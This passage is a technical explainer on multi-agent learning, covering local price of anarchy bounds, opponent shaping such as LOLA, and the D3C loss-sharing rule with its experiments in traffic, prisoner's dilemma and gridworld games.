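Each agent prefers to take the full step whatever the other does, so the end of the segment is the only equilibrium of the restricted game. The total loss there is 2.2, and the lowest total on the segment is 2, at the start, so the local price of anarchy is 2.2/2 = 1.1. Without the restriction, the game has no equilibrium, because each agent can always gain by lowering its number further.

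### The bound

Gemp and colleagues proved that the local price of anarchy is at most

maxᵢ { 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² / (μ̄ fᵢ) ) },

apart from an error of order Δt². The table explains the symbols, with their values for either agent in the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δt | Size of the step | 0.1 |
| fᵢ | Agent i's present loss | 1 |
| ∇ᵢfᵢ | Slope of agent i's loss in its own strategy | 1 |
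| dfᵢ/dt | Rate at which agent i's loss changes when all agents move | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| d/dt log fᵢ | The same rate divided by fᵢ | 1 |
| μ̄ | A positive constant chosen by the user | 10 |
| ReLU(z) | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | – |
| maxᵢ | The largest value for any agent | – |

The bound in the example is 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.11, slightly above the true value of 1.1.

The central quantity in the bound is dfᵢ/dt, the rate at which agent i's loss changes. Agent i's own step lowers its loss at a rate of ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖², and the other agents' steps can raise or lower it. The bound exceeds 1 if the other agents' steps raise some agent's loss by more than its own step lowers it. ReLU sets the result to 1 for an agent whose loss is falling fast enough.

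The term with μ̄ cancels some of the credit for an agent's own improvement. If μ̄ = 1, it cancels all of that credit, so the bound depends only on the agents' effects on each other and is 1.2 in the example. As μ̄ grows, the term vanishes and the bound falls to 1.1. The published paper describes μ̄ as an upper bound on the smoothness constant μ, but the proof uses it as an upper bound on 1 − μ, which is why a larger μ̄ gives a tighter result.

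The theorem makes three assumptions. Losses must be positive because the formula divides by them. Each agent's gradient must be *Lipschitz*, which means that it changes by at most a constant βᵢ times the distance the agents move. The step must also be small enough for the gradient to keep roughly the same direction throughout. In the game of effort, for example, a step of size 1 is too large because it would take an agent from effort x to −x, past the lowest point of its own cost.

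The local price, like the global ratio, depends on where zero loss is set. If we add 9 to both losses in the example, the same step raises each from 10 to 10.1, and the local price is only 1.01. The rate dfᵢ/dt does not change, and Gemp and colleagues use this rate, without the logarithm, in their learning rule.

### The proof by smoothness

Suppose every agent except i has taken its step. The proof first compares agent i's loss if it stays behind with its loss if it moves too:

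fᵢ(xᵢ, x′₋ᵢ) ≥ fᵢ(x′) + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is about Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖². The Lipschitz assumption ensures that moving still pays after the others have moved. In the example, an agent that stays behind loses −1 + 2.2 = 1.2, compared with 1.1 if it moves, so aᵢ = 0.1.

The smoothness condition limits the sum of the losses on the left. Applied with x in place of the optimum and x′ in place of the equilibrium, it gives

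Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, x′₋ᵢ) ≤ λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + μ Σᵢ fᵢ(x′).

Together, the two inequalities give

Σᵢ aᵢ ≤ λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) − (1 − μ) Σᵢ fᵢ(x′).

Gemp and colleagues now let each agent choose constants λᵢ and μᵢ that satisfy this condition for its own losses. Dividing agent i's inequality by (1 − μᵢ)fᵢ(x) gives

λᵢ/(1 − μᵢ) ≥ fᵢ(x′)/fᵢ(x) + aᵢ/((1 − μᵢ) fᵢ(x)).

The agent wants the left side to be as small as possible because λ/(1 − μ) is the smoothness bound. The right side falls as 1 − μᵢ rises, so the agent sets 1 − μᵢ to its largest allowed value, μ̄. In the example, this gives 1.1 + 0.1/μ̄. To first order in the step size, fᵢ(x′)/fᵢ(x) equals 1 + Δt · d/dt log fᵢ. Substituting this, raising any value below 1 to 1, and taking the maximum over all agents gives the theorem.

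The argument has a gap. A smooth game must satisfy the combined inequality, but a game can satisfy it without being smooth, as Gemp and colleagues acknowledge. The usual theorem about smooth games therefore does not apply to constants chosen in this way. Fortunately, it isn't needed. The aᵢ are not negative, so the combined inequality itself implies

Σᵢ fᵢ(x′) / Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

It remains to show that the ratio on the left is the local price of anarchy whenever the total loss is rising. We can show this directly, without the smoothness constants.

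### A shorter route

If the step is small enough, an agent with a nonzero slope keeps lowering its own loss as it moves along its part of the segment, no matter how far the others move. Every agent therefore takes the full step, so x′ is the only equilibrium of the restricted game.

To first order, the total loss changes in a straight line between x and x′, so it is lowest at one end. If the total is falling, it is lowest at x′, which is also the equilibrium, and the local price is 1. If the total is rising, it is lowest at x, and the local price is

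Σᵢ fᵢ(x′) / Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

This ratio is an average of the agents' individual ratios fᵢ(x′)/fᵢ(x), weighted by their present losses. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so

local price of anarchy ≤ maxᵢ { 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log fᵢ ) },

again apart from an error of order Δt². This is the theorem without the μ̄ term, so it is slightly stronger. In the example, both agents have the same ratio of 1.1, and the bound is exact. Gemp and colleagues use the example to show that their own bound is tight in some games when μ̄ is very large, but they do not expect it to be tight in general.

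The shorter route also shows how an agent can make the estimate. The agent records its loss before and after all the agents take a step, then divides the later loss by the earlier one. It doesn't need to know the other agents' strategies or losses, or how many agents there are.

The bound can be loose. Suppose a step raises one agent's loss from 1 to 1.2 and lowers another's from 10 to 9.5. The total falls from 11 to 10.7, so the local price is 1, but the bound is 1.2 because of the agent with the small loss.

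The local price is also a weak standard. Suppose agent 1's part of a step lowers the total loss by 3 and agent 2's part raises it by 2. The total loss falls by 1 and the local price is 1. The group would do better if only agent 1 moved, but the segment does not include that outcome.

### A warning that fades

In the game of effort, agent 1 loses x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ) and agent 2 loses x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ). Each number x therefore contributes x² + 1/(x² + κ) to the total loss. With u = x² + κ, this contribution is u + 1/u − κ, which has its minimum of 2 − κ at u = 1. At the only equilibrium, (0, 0), each number contributes 1/κ. The global price of anarchy is therefore 1/(κ(2 − κ)), or about 5.3 for κ = 0.1.

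Both agents start at the optimum and follow their gradients with steps of size 0.01. The table shows the local price at several points along their descent and the estimate from the formula without the μ̄ term.

| Effort of each agent | Each agent's loss | Loss relative to the optimum | Local price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 2.18 | 1.15 | 1.017 | 1.017 |
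| 0.5 | 3.11 | 1.64 | 1.024 | 1.023 |
| 0.3 | 5.35 | 2.82 | 1.018 | 1.018 |
| 0.1 | 9.10 | 4.79 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.26 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The estimate is above 1 for most of the descent, so the agents get a warning. But it measures how fast the losses are rising rather than how high they are, so it peaks around the middle and then falls while the losses keep growing. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so the segment shrinks to a single point and the local price is 1 by definition. The same is true wherever all the gradients are zero, whether the agents have stopped at the best outcome or the worst.

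The estimate is also 1 at the optimum, although the agents are about to leave it, because the total loss is flat there and a small step changes it very little. The μ̄ term helps here because it depends on whether the agents are still moving. With μ̄ = 1, the bound at the optimum is 1.019. The term does not help at (0, 0), where nobody moves.

While the total loss is rising in this game, each local price is the total after a step divided by the total before it, so the product of the local prices along the path is the last total divided by the first. This product approaches the global ratio of 5.3 if the agents start at the optimum, but only 10/5.35, or about 1.9, if they start at an effort of 0.3. Agents would have to remember the whole path to calculate the product, and it equals the global ratio only if they started at the optimum and ended at the worst equilibrium.

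The error of order Δt² becomes noticeable with larger steps. At an effort of 0.5, a step of 0.1 raises the losses by 29%, while the estimate gives only 23%. Adding the μ̄ term with μ̄ = 1 raises the estimate to 26%, which is still too low. So the formula is a true upper bound only in the limit of small steps.

The Braess network is harder to handle because its equilibrium lies at the edge of what the drivers can choose. Suppose each of the four drivers takes the shortcut with probability p and splits the remaining trips evenly between the old routes. The average trip then takes 70 − 5p + 15p² minutes. As the drivers learn, p rises. The local price is 1 until p reaches 1/6, because trips are getting shorter, and above 1 after that. At p = 1 the drivers can't raise p any further, so the local price returns to 1. But their slopes are not zero, since each driver would still save time by raising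 p if it could go above 1, and putting these slopes into the formula gives an estimate above 1. Whether the estimate exceeds 1 at the equilibrium therefore depends on how a program represents the drivers' strategies and handles the edge.

Agents can also miss a better outcome without their losses ever rising. Gemp and colleagues describe a game in which two agents share the goal of minimizing the total loss. After adding a constant to keep the losses positive, the total is 1 at one resting point and 1.25 at another. Where the agents start determines which point gradient descent reaches. On the way to the worse one, the total falls at every small step, so the local price is 1 throughout.

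### The worst-off agent

Gemp and colleagues also derived a bound for the egalitarian version of the local price, which replaces the total loss with the largest individual loss:

1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log(maxᵢ fᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² / (μ̄ maxᵢ fᵢ) ).

Suppose a step lowers one agent's loss from 1 to 0.4 and raises another's from 10 to 10.5. The total falls from 11 to 10.9, so the ordinary local price is 1. The largest loss rises by 5%, so the egalitarian local price is 1.05.

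The egalitarian bound does not split into separate estimates for each agent. Evaluating it requires knowing which agent has the largest loss, and the μ̄ term requires every agent's gradient.

### Why anticipating the other agent does not help

Opponent-shaping methods also fail in the game of effort, and their update rules show exactly why. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced one such method, known as LOLA. A LOLA agent chooses its strategy to do well *after* the other agent's next step, Δx₂, which it assumes will be an ordinary gradient step, −α∇₂f₂. As Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) write it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, agent 1 then follows the slope

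∇₁f₁ + (∇₂₁f₁)ᵀ Δx₂ + (∇₁Δx₂)ᵀ ∇₂f₁.

The first term is agent 1's ordinary gradient. The middle term accounts for how agent 2's step will change that gradient. The last term, which lets LOLA agents shape each other's learning, accounts for agent 1's influence on the step itself.

In the game of effort, the ordinary gradient is 2x₁, and both corrections are zero. Agent 1's loss is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so agent 2's step doesn't change agent 1's gradient. Agent 2's step is −2αx₂, which doesn't depend on x₁, so agent 1 doesn't influence it.

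Other versions of the method combine the same terms differently. Foerster and colleagues originally left out the middle term. LookAhead keeps it and leaves out the last term. Letcher and colleagues' method, Stable Opponent Shaping, adjusts the weight of the last term during learning. In this game, all three reduce to plain gradient descent and end at (0, 0).

The formula above is an approximation for small steps, but the exact version of LOLA, which *COLA* (2022) sets beside it, has the same problem. It gives agent 1 the loss

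x₁² + 1/((1 − 2α)²x₂² + κ),

and the slope in x₁ is still 2x₁. Looking further ahead changes nothing. After k steps, agent 2's effort is (1 − 2α)ᵏx₂, whatever agent 1 does.

The weaknesses of LOLA that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists don't explain the failure in the game of effort, because M-FOS, a later method that avoids them, would have no more influence there than LOLA. These weaknesses include that LOLA must know the other agent's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on that agent's updates. M-FOS instead learns from experience how to influence others over the long run.

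LOLA does help in games where strategies can respond to past behavior. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy specifies how likely an agent is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, so one agent's strategy affects what the other gains by changing its own. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, while ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting. If the game of effort were repeated and each agent could base its effort on the other's past effort, the corrections could be nonzero.

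Even where agents can influence each other, anticipating each other's learning may increase their total loss. Letcher and colleagues imagine two agents facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle, pedalling with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their forces work against each other. The lowest possible total loss is −0.5. Ordinary gradient learners settle where x + y = 1, with a total loss of 0. With α = 0.1, LOLA agents settle where x + y = 4/3, with a total loss of about 0.89, because each expects the other to give way and so pedals harder.

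The local price is above 1 on the way down in the game of effort because it includes the harm from the other agent's step. For agent 1, that harm grows at a rate of

4x₂²/(x₂² + κ)².

This expression depends only on agent 2's effort, so the harm shrinks only if agent 2 moves differently. That requires giving agent 2 a different loss to minimize, such as one that includes part of agent 1's loss.

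## The D3C learning rule and its experiments, 2020 to 2022

Gemp and colleagues designed D3C ("decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise"), a learning rule that lets agents change each other's losses as they learn. Each agent learns both how to act and how much of its own loss to pass on to each of the others. It changes these amounts when its estimate of the local price of anarchy rises above 1.

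### Passing losses to other agents

A *mixing matrix* A records who passes what to whom. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's loss that goes to agent j, and Aᵢᵢ is the share agent i keeps. Agent i controls row i, whose entries cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Agent j then minimizes a mixed loss consisting of everything that reaches it:

fⱼᴬ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ fᵢ.

Here is an example with three agents.

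| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's loss of 10 | 90%, or 9 | 10%, or 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's loss of 20 | 30%, or 6 | 70%, or 14 | 0 |
| Agent 3's loss of 4 | 50%, or 2 | 0 | 50%, or 2 |
| Mixed loss | 17 | 15 | 2 |

Every agent hands out exactly 100% of its loss, so mixing leaves the total at 34, and it preserves the total at every other joint choice too. Mixing therefore changes the agents' incentives and equilibria but not the social optimum. Because mixing preserves the total, it also can't shrink the ratio by adding a constant to everyone's loss.

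Small shares can make a large difference. Suppose each agent in the game of effort passes a share s of its loss to the other. The part of agent 1's mixed loss that depends on its own effort is then (1 − s)x₁² + s/(x₁² + κ), which is lowest where x₁² = √(s/(1 − s)) − κ, or at zero effort if that number is negative. With κ = 0.1, the equilibrium moves as follows:

| Share passed on | Effort at equilibrium | Each agent's original loss |
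|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 9.95 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 3.23 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.90 |

Drivers in the Braess network have to share much more. Suppose each of the four passes a share s of their travel time to the other three, divided equally. When everyone uses the shortcut, a driver who returns to an old route loses 5 minutes and saves the others 30 in total. This lowers the driver's mixed loss only if s is above 1/3. Keeping drivers at the best split across routes takes even more sharing, because the first to try the shortcut saves 15 minutes and adds only 20 to the others' total. That driver stops gaining from the switch when s reaches 9/13, about 69%. If all four shared everything equally, s would be 75%.

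Equal sharing makes the group's average loss every agent's goal, but Gemp and colleagues give three reasons not to impose it from the start. All agents would have to communicate all their goals to each other. An agent that is doing well may refuse to trade its low loss for the group's higher average. And if the agents are competitors whose losses always add up to the same number, the average never changes, so they have nothing to minimize. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used a mixing matrix of this kind, but its developers raised the shares by hand during training, from 6% per teammate to 20%. D3C agents start by keeping 99% of their own loss and learn for themselves whether to share more.

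### From the bound to an update

The bound on the local price of anarchy is the largest of several terms, one per agent, which D3C agents base on their mixed losses. The largest of several non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, so the agents can push the bound down by each reducing its own term. Gemp and colleagues then simplify the term in two ways. They drop the logarithm, so that the rule also works with negative losses, and they replace the part containing μ̄ with a constant ε. Agent i updates its row of weights by gradient descent on what is left:

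Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η · ∇ ReLU( dfᵢᴬ/dt + ε ),

where η is a learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to Aᵢ. (In practice each weight is multiplied by a factor and the row rescaled to add up to 1. A weight of exactly zero could never grow under such a rule, which is why the agents don't start at 100%.)

To see which way the weights move, write out the rate at which agent i's mixed loss changes when everybody follows their own gradient:

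dfᵢᴬ/dt = −Σₖ ∇ₖfᵢᴬ · ∇ₖfₖᴬ.

If agent i passes a little more of its loss to agent j, then agent j's gradient ∇ⱼfⱼᴬ tilts towards reducing fᵢ. Per unit of extra share, the rate changes by

−∇ⱼfᵢᴬ · ∇ⱼfᵢ.

As long as agent i's mixed loss is mostly its own loss, this is roughly the negative of a square. Passing loss to agent j therefore slows the rise in agent i's loss, and the effect is strongest for the agents with the most influence over that loss.

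In the game of effort, with both efforts at 0.5 and no sharing yet, agent 1's own step lowers its loss at a rate of 1 and agent 2's step raises it at a rate of 8.16, a net rise of 7.16. If agent 1 passes 1% of its loss to agent 2, the net rate falls to 6.44, mainly because agent 2 now reduces its effort more slowly. Agent 1 can influence the direction of agent 2's step through its sharing weights, but not through its effort.

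### Win-stay, lose-shift

With ε = 0, the ReLU has zero gradient while an agent's mixed loss is falling, so the weights change only when the loss is rising. Gemp and colleagues call this "improve-stay, suffer-shift" and relate it to win-stay, lose-shift, the older rule of repeating a choice that worked and changing one that did not.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) made that rule famous in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, which reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations. Its strength is that agents can recover from mistakes. Suppose two such agents are cooperating and one defects by accident. The victim has lost, so it switches to defection, while the other has won and keeps defecting. Now both lose, so both switch back to cooperating. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat agents would keep taking turns to retaliate.

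The rule is not the best in general. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that does well in every setting. Gemp and colleagues call the rule psychologically plausible, citing *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), which found that people's choices in the laboratory cycled persistently instead of being random. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes an experiment that fits the rule less neatly, in which the size of the rewards affected how often people stayed after a win, but not how often they switched after a loss.

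None of this is much evidence for D3C, which differs from win-stay, lose-shift in what makes an agent change. Two agents stuck in mutual defection are losing, so win-stay, lose-shift makes them change. But their losses are steady, and a D3C agent with ε = 0 reacts only to losses that are getting worse, so it would not change its weights.

### Where the weights stop

So with ε = 0, the weights freeze at any rest point, good or bad. In the game of effort, suppose both agents start at the social optimum and share 1% of their losses. Their efforts fall and their losses rise, so they share more, which raises the effort at which they would settle. Once their falling effort meets this rising target, the efforts and losses stop changing, and so do the weights. This might happen at a share of 10%, with an effort of 0.48 and a loss of 3.23 each. The faster the weights learn relative to the efforts,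 the closer to the optimum the agents end up.

Agents that start with an effort of 0.01 do much worse, and each ends up losing 9.95. At a share of 1% their target is 0.02, so they work slightly harder, their losses fall slightly, and they never share more than they did at the start.

A positive ε prevents both failures. The ReLU is then active at rest points too, so the weights keep changing as long as more sharing would help. Let g be the slope of agent 1's loss in agent 2's effort. At a rest point where both agents pass on a share s, the effect of agent 1's passing on a little more is

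−g²(1 − 2s)/(1 − s).

This is negative until s reaches ½, so the agents come to share equally and their efforts become optimal. The exception is the point (0, 0) with no sharing, where g is zero and even a positive ε changes nothing.

With ε = 0, an agent that can steadily reduce its own loss never has to share anything, so Gemp and colleagues argue that the rule poses little risk to selfish agents. The drawback of a positive ε is that an agent also changes its weights when its loss is steady or falling slowly.

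### Learning from returns alone

The exact update requires derivatives of the other agents' losses, which reinforcement learners don't have. They only see rewards. For them, Gemp and colleagues replaced the derivative with trial and error:

1. The agent picks a random direction and shifts its weights slightly in that direction.
2. It keeps the shifted weights for a trial of random length, between 5 and 10 training updates in the larger games. All agents broadcast their rewards after every action and train on the mixed rewards.
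3. At the end, the agent compares its average return with that of the previous trial. With ε = 0, it moves its original weights *away* from the shift if returns fell, in proportion to the fall, and leaves them unchanged if returns rose.
4. It picks a new direction and starts again.

This needs very little information, but each trial is noisy because the other agents are running their own trials and everyone's behaviour is changing. Gemp and colleagues assume that the comparison remains accurate enough.

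For three of the games below, Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch, they set ε to 100. At this value the agent backs away from every shift it tries, even one that raises the return, and goes only slightly further after a bad trial. Suppose the average return falls by 10 over a trial of five updates, or 2 per update. With their learning rate of 0.001, the agent then moves its weights away from the shift by 0.001 × (100 + 2) = 0.102 on a logarithmic scale. If the return had risen by 10, it would have moved them by 0.098 in the same direction. Because the shifts are random, the moves of about 0.1 cancel out on average, and the small differences add up to the gradient over many trials, though the weights wander a good deal in the meantime.

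### What is proved

Gemp and colleagues judge their rule by four standards from economics: it should maximize welfare, conserve the total, leave each participant better off for taking part, and lead to an equilibrium. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mechanism can meet all four in general, so they aim to meet them approximately.

Budget balance, the conservation of the total, is the only property guaranteed exactly. It always holds, including during trials, because the rows of the matrix add up to 1. Many other methods for sharing rewards let agents create new rewards to hand out.

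The evidence that agents gain by taking part comes from experiments, most of them with agents in identical positions. As two further safeguards, agents begin by bearing nearly all of their own loss, and a penalty can pull them back towards that state. Gemp and colleagues set the penalty to zero or nearly zero in their experiments.

A theorem shows that gradient descent leads to a unique Nash equilibrium of the game with mixed losses, not the original game, for any fixed weights. Its conditions are narrow. Every agent's loss must be convex, each strategy variable must affect its own slope more strongly than all the others do together, and strategies must be free to take any value. Even then, the total loss at the equilibrium may be far from the optimum. The theorem covers neither the Braess network, where strategies are probabilities and therefore bounded, nor the reinforcement-learning games.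 There is no proof that the weights converge or that the price of anarchy falls to 1.

### Traffic

The evidence that D3C improves welfare therefore comes from experiments. The first consisted of 1,000 runs on the four-driver Braess network, starting from random strategies and using exact gradients. The average ratio was close to 1 with D3C, compared with 80/65 with plain gradient descent. Without the shortcut, the ratio was close to 1 with either method, so the ability to share did no harm in that case.

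Gemp and colleagues then generated 1,000 random networks of the same shape. On the narrow roads, each driver added between 1 and 20 minutes. The wide roads took 10 to 20 minutes longer than a narrow road carrying all four drivers. They chose the shortcut's length so that every driver would prefer it, even though all of them taking it was worse than the best split between the old routes. Drivers with D3C had shorter commutes on average than drivers without it. Because every network contained a dilemma, the test provides little evidence about networks where selfish driving works well.

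### A prisoner's dilemma with ten players

The second experiment extends the prisoner's dilemma to n players. Player i chooses a separate number xᵢⱼ for every other player j, where 0 means defecting against j and larger numbers mean cooperating more. Each player wants to defect against everyone, wants everyone to cooperate with it at a level c, and wants the others to defect against each other. The loss is the sum of the squared distances from these wishes. With two players and c = 1,

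f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²  and  f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)².

In the only equilibrium, everyone defects completely. Each player then loses c² for each of the n − 1 players who fail to cooperate with it, so the total loss is n(n − 1)c². The total is lowest at xᵢⱼ = c/n, where it is (n − 1)²c². The price of anarchy is therefore n/(n − 1), whatever the value of c.

Gemp and colleagues instead give n/(c(n − 1)), which grows without limit as c shrinks, because their total at the equilibrium has c where it should have c². The ratio cannot depend on c, since halving c and all the strategies divides every loss by four and leaves the ratio unchanged. The two formulas agree when c = 1, so the runs with that value are the ones to rely on. In those runs, the baseline ratio was only 10/9 with ten players and 2 with two players. D3C reduced both to 1, with almost no variation over 1,000 runs. For a further set of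 runs with ten players and c = 1/9, Gemp and colleagues list the price of anarchy as 10, but the correct value is again 10/9.

In a single two-player run they plot, both players start by minimizing their own losses and end by minimizing the average of the two. The game's equilibrium is easy to calculate when each player passes on a share s. Both play x = s and lose s² + (1 − s)², which falls steadily from 1 without sharing to ½ with equal sharing.

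### When some players refuse

Gemp and colleagues also considered a mixed population, in which m of the n players always defect and the rest use D3C. The D3C players come out ahead, provided there are at least two of them. With c = 1, the losses are as follows when three out of ten defect:

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Each D3C player | 3 + 6²/7 ≈ 8.14 |
| Each defector | 9 + 6/7 ≈ 9.86 |
| Each player if all ten defect | 9.00 |
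| Each player if all ten cooperate | 8.10 |

This happens because players can withhold cooperation from particular opponents. When one of the seven D3C players defects against the three defectors, it lowers its own loss and those of its six partners, so sharing losses doesn't change its choice. The seven still cooperate with one another. A defector gets no cooperation from anyone, and its loss also rises when others cooperate, which adds the final 6/7. The proof assumes that the D3C players reach the optimum of the smaller game among themselves, as they did in the experiments.

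In many dilemmas, nobody can be excluded like this. If one driver in the Braess network always takes the shortcut, the other three do best for themselves when one of them takes it too. The three then average 70 minutes, while the selfish driver needs 60, less than the 65 minutes of a fully cooperative group. The result about defectors therefore seems to be a property of this version of the prisoner's dilemma.

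### Two prey and a predator

The other experiments used reinforcement learning. In *Trust-Your-Brother*, a programmed predator chases two learning agents around a table, on a ring of six cells. The predator moves towards the nearer agent and stops when it is next to it. An agent loses 1 point for every step it ends next to the predator and 0.01 points for trying to move. The two agents start side by side, so the one nearer the predator can escape only if the other gets out of its way.

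The agent further away gains nothing by moving and loses 0.01 points if it does. If moving saves its partner 1 point, a share of about 1% in the partner's reward is enough to make moving worthwhile. Each agent was the one in danger in half of the training episodes, so both could benefit from sharing rewards. Over 1,000 runs with ε = 0, D3C agents approached the highest possible total return by giving more weight to each other's rewards, while ordinary policy-gradient learners fell short of it.

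### Coins

In the *Coins* game, two agents move around a five-by-five grid where coins of two types appear, one type for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, the other loses 2. Episodes last 500 steps. An agent loses by taking the other's coin once each agent passes on more than a third of its rewards, because the taker then keeps less than 2/3 of a point and bears more than 2/3 of a point of the other's loss.

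Gemp and colleagues chose the settings on five training runs and averaged the results of ten others. They compared D3C with an imitation method designed to reciprocate, and used fully cooperative agents, trained on the total reward, as an upper reference. The D3C agents' returns approached those of the cooperative agents.

In a run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then started cooperating again. During the lapse, both agents' weights swung sharply towards their own rewards. Such swings occurred under various settings.

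The large ε may be part of the explanation. The agents in that run started by keeping 90% of their rewards. Random moves of 0.1 per trial would typically take them from there to equal sharing within about 500 trials, and could take them back again. Independent drift doesn't explain everything, however, because the two agents' weights moved together. The correlations between their changes ranged from 0.19 to 0.34, higher than for any pairing of agents from different runs, with a p-value of 0.018. Comparing them with agents whose weights only drift would show how much of the cooperation comes from the rule.

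### Cleanup and HarvestPatch

In *Cleanup*, five agents earn rewards by eating apples. The apples grow only if an agent keeps a river clean, but cleaning earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others. D3C raised both total and individual rewards compared with selfish learners.

Agents trained directly on total reward always ended up with three eating and two cleaning, and the two cleaners sacrificed their own rewards. The D3C agents took turns, and all five had positive returns. D3C therefore did better on the egalitarian measure, which is based on the worst-off agent.

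Gemp and colleagues also tested D3C on a simplified Cleanup game that Yang and co-authors had used for LIO, a method in which agents learn to give each other rewards. D3C came close to the optimum, and LIO appears to do so as well. The comparison is inconclusive for two reasons. Selfish learners also did well in Gemp and colleagues' runs, although Yang and co-authors had found that they failed. LIO also needs access to every other agent's policy, which Gemp and colleagues' decentralized software could not provide. They therefore compared their curves with those in the LIO paper instead of running both methods side by side.

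In *HarvestPatch*, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies out if the agents pick from it too heavily. The group does best if it spreads its picking evenly. Here D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

### Stopping short of maximal welfare

Two small games had aims other than maximizing total welfare. One imitates an election between two parties with two candidates each. Candidates can attack rivals in their own party, which weakens the party in the zero-sum final contest. After 1,000 steps, the candidates in each party had formed a team, and the two teams still competed. Each candidate kept about 46% of its loss, passed about 46% to its party colleague and sent about 4% to each opponent.

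The other game has losses

f₁ = x₁²  and  f₂ = x₂² − 1.1x₁².

Raising x₁ increases agent 1's loss but reduces agent 2's by 10% more, so the total loss falls without limit as agent 1's loss grows. At the only equilibrium, both losses are 0. D3C stopped at losses of 1.08 and −1.16. By then agent 1's mixed loss gave its own loss about 1.1 times the weight of agent 2's, so the two effects of x₁ cancelled out and agent 1 stopped raising it. Gemp and colleagues count this as a kind of aversion to inequality. It results from the same early stopping that leaves agents at bad rest points in other games.

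### Where the rule fails

Complete sharing does not guarantee the optimum either, as the game with totals of 1 and 1.25 illustrated. In its original form, two agents with two actions each earn a joint reward only if they choose different actions. One of the two successful combinations is worth 1 and the other ¾. Two agents that start with uniformly random probabilities and share everything equally end at the worse combination about 37% of the time. (Gemp and colleagues put the figure at 3/7.) The total loss falls throughout learning, so D3C has nothing to correct. In other experiments where Gemp and colleagues could not obtain the true optimum, they divided by the loss of fully cooperative learners, which may also have been stuck short of the optimum.

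Two variants of the rule failed in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, each agent chose its weights to slow the rise of its original loss instead of its mixed loss. This seems the more natural goal, since an agent can reduce its mixed loss by shifting it to others. It worked with two players but not with three, five or ten. In the second, agents chose whose losses to take on instead of whom to give their own to. Such an agent takes on more loss immediately, on the chance that knowing more about the others' losses will help it reduce its own later. This variant made no significant progress.

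In the version that works, the sharing agent benefits immediately. Gemp and colleagues compare passing on a loss to stealing a reward. The thief gets relief, and the victim learns how its behaviour affects the thief.

### What agents have to accept

The rule makes several demands on everyone who takes part:

- Agents broadcast their rewards honestly after every action.
- They accept any share of loss that others pass to them.
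- They train on the mixed reward, even when their own reward would have them act differently.
- They measure their rewards on a common scale, since otherwise the mixed sum has no clear meaning.

D3C cannot check the losses that agents report, and an agent can gain by exaggerating its own. Suppose the two players of the prisoner's dilemma share their losses equally, but player 1 reports three times its true loss. Player 2 then minimizes x₂² + 3(x₂ − 1)² and raises its cooperation from ½ to ¾. If player 1 keeps playing ½, its true loss falls from 0.50 to 0.31, player 2's rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and the total rises from 1 to 1.125.

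Each broadcast is a single number, which is far less data than a whole strategy, but every agent needs broadcasts from all the others. Gemp and colleagues suggest that agents in large groups could share with only a few others at a time, and leave this to later work.

An agent cannot refuse a loss that another agent passes to it. Gemp and colleagues see the exchange of relief for information as the beginnings of a market, but one without negotiation, because the agent passing on a loss "is always able to force a transaction".

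## Agreements to share rewards, from 2020

D3C agents pass on their losses whether or not the recipients agree, and they learn how much to pass on only by trial and error. Since 2020, other researchers have studied how agents might share rewards voluntarily and how little sharing would be enough.

Much of this work uses the same prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating gives the other player 2 points, and defecting gives the defector 1 point. Two cooperators therefore get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Defecting always pays 1 point more than cooperating, so selfish players end up with a total of 2 instead of 4, and the price of anarchy is 2. (Some of the experiments subtract 3 from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged.)

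### Where the shared reward comes from

The simplest method, *gifting*, introduced by Lupu and Precup in 2020, adds an action that sends reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In the budget version, each agent has a fixed amount to give away per episode, so gifts add to the total reward up to that limit. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues let agents give away some of their own reward in risky coordination games, and found that the agents then reached the better equilibrium more often.

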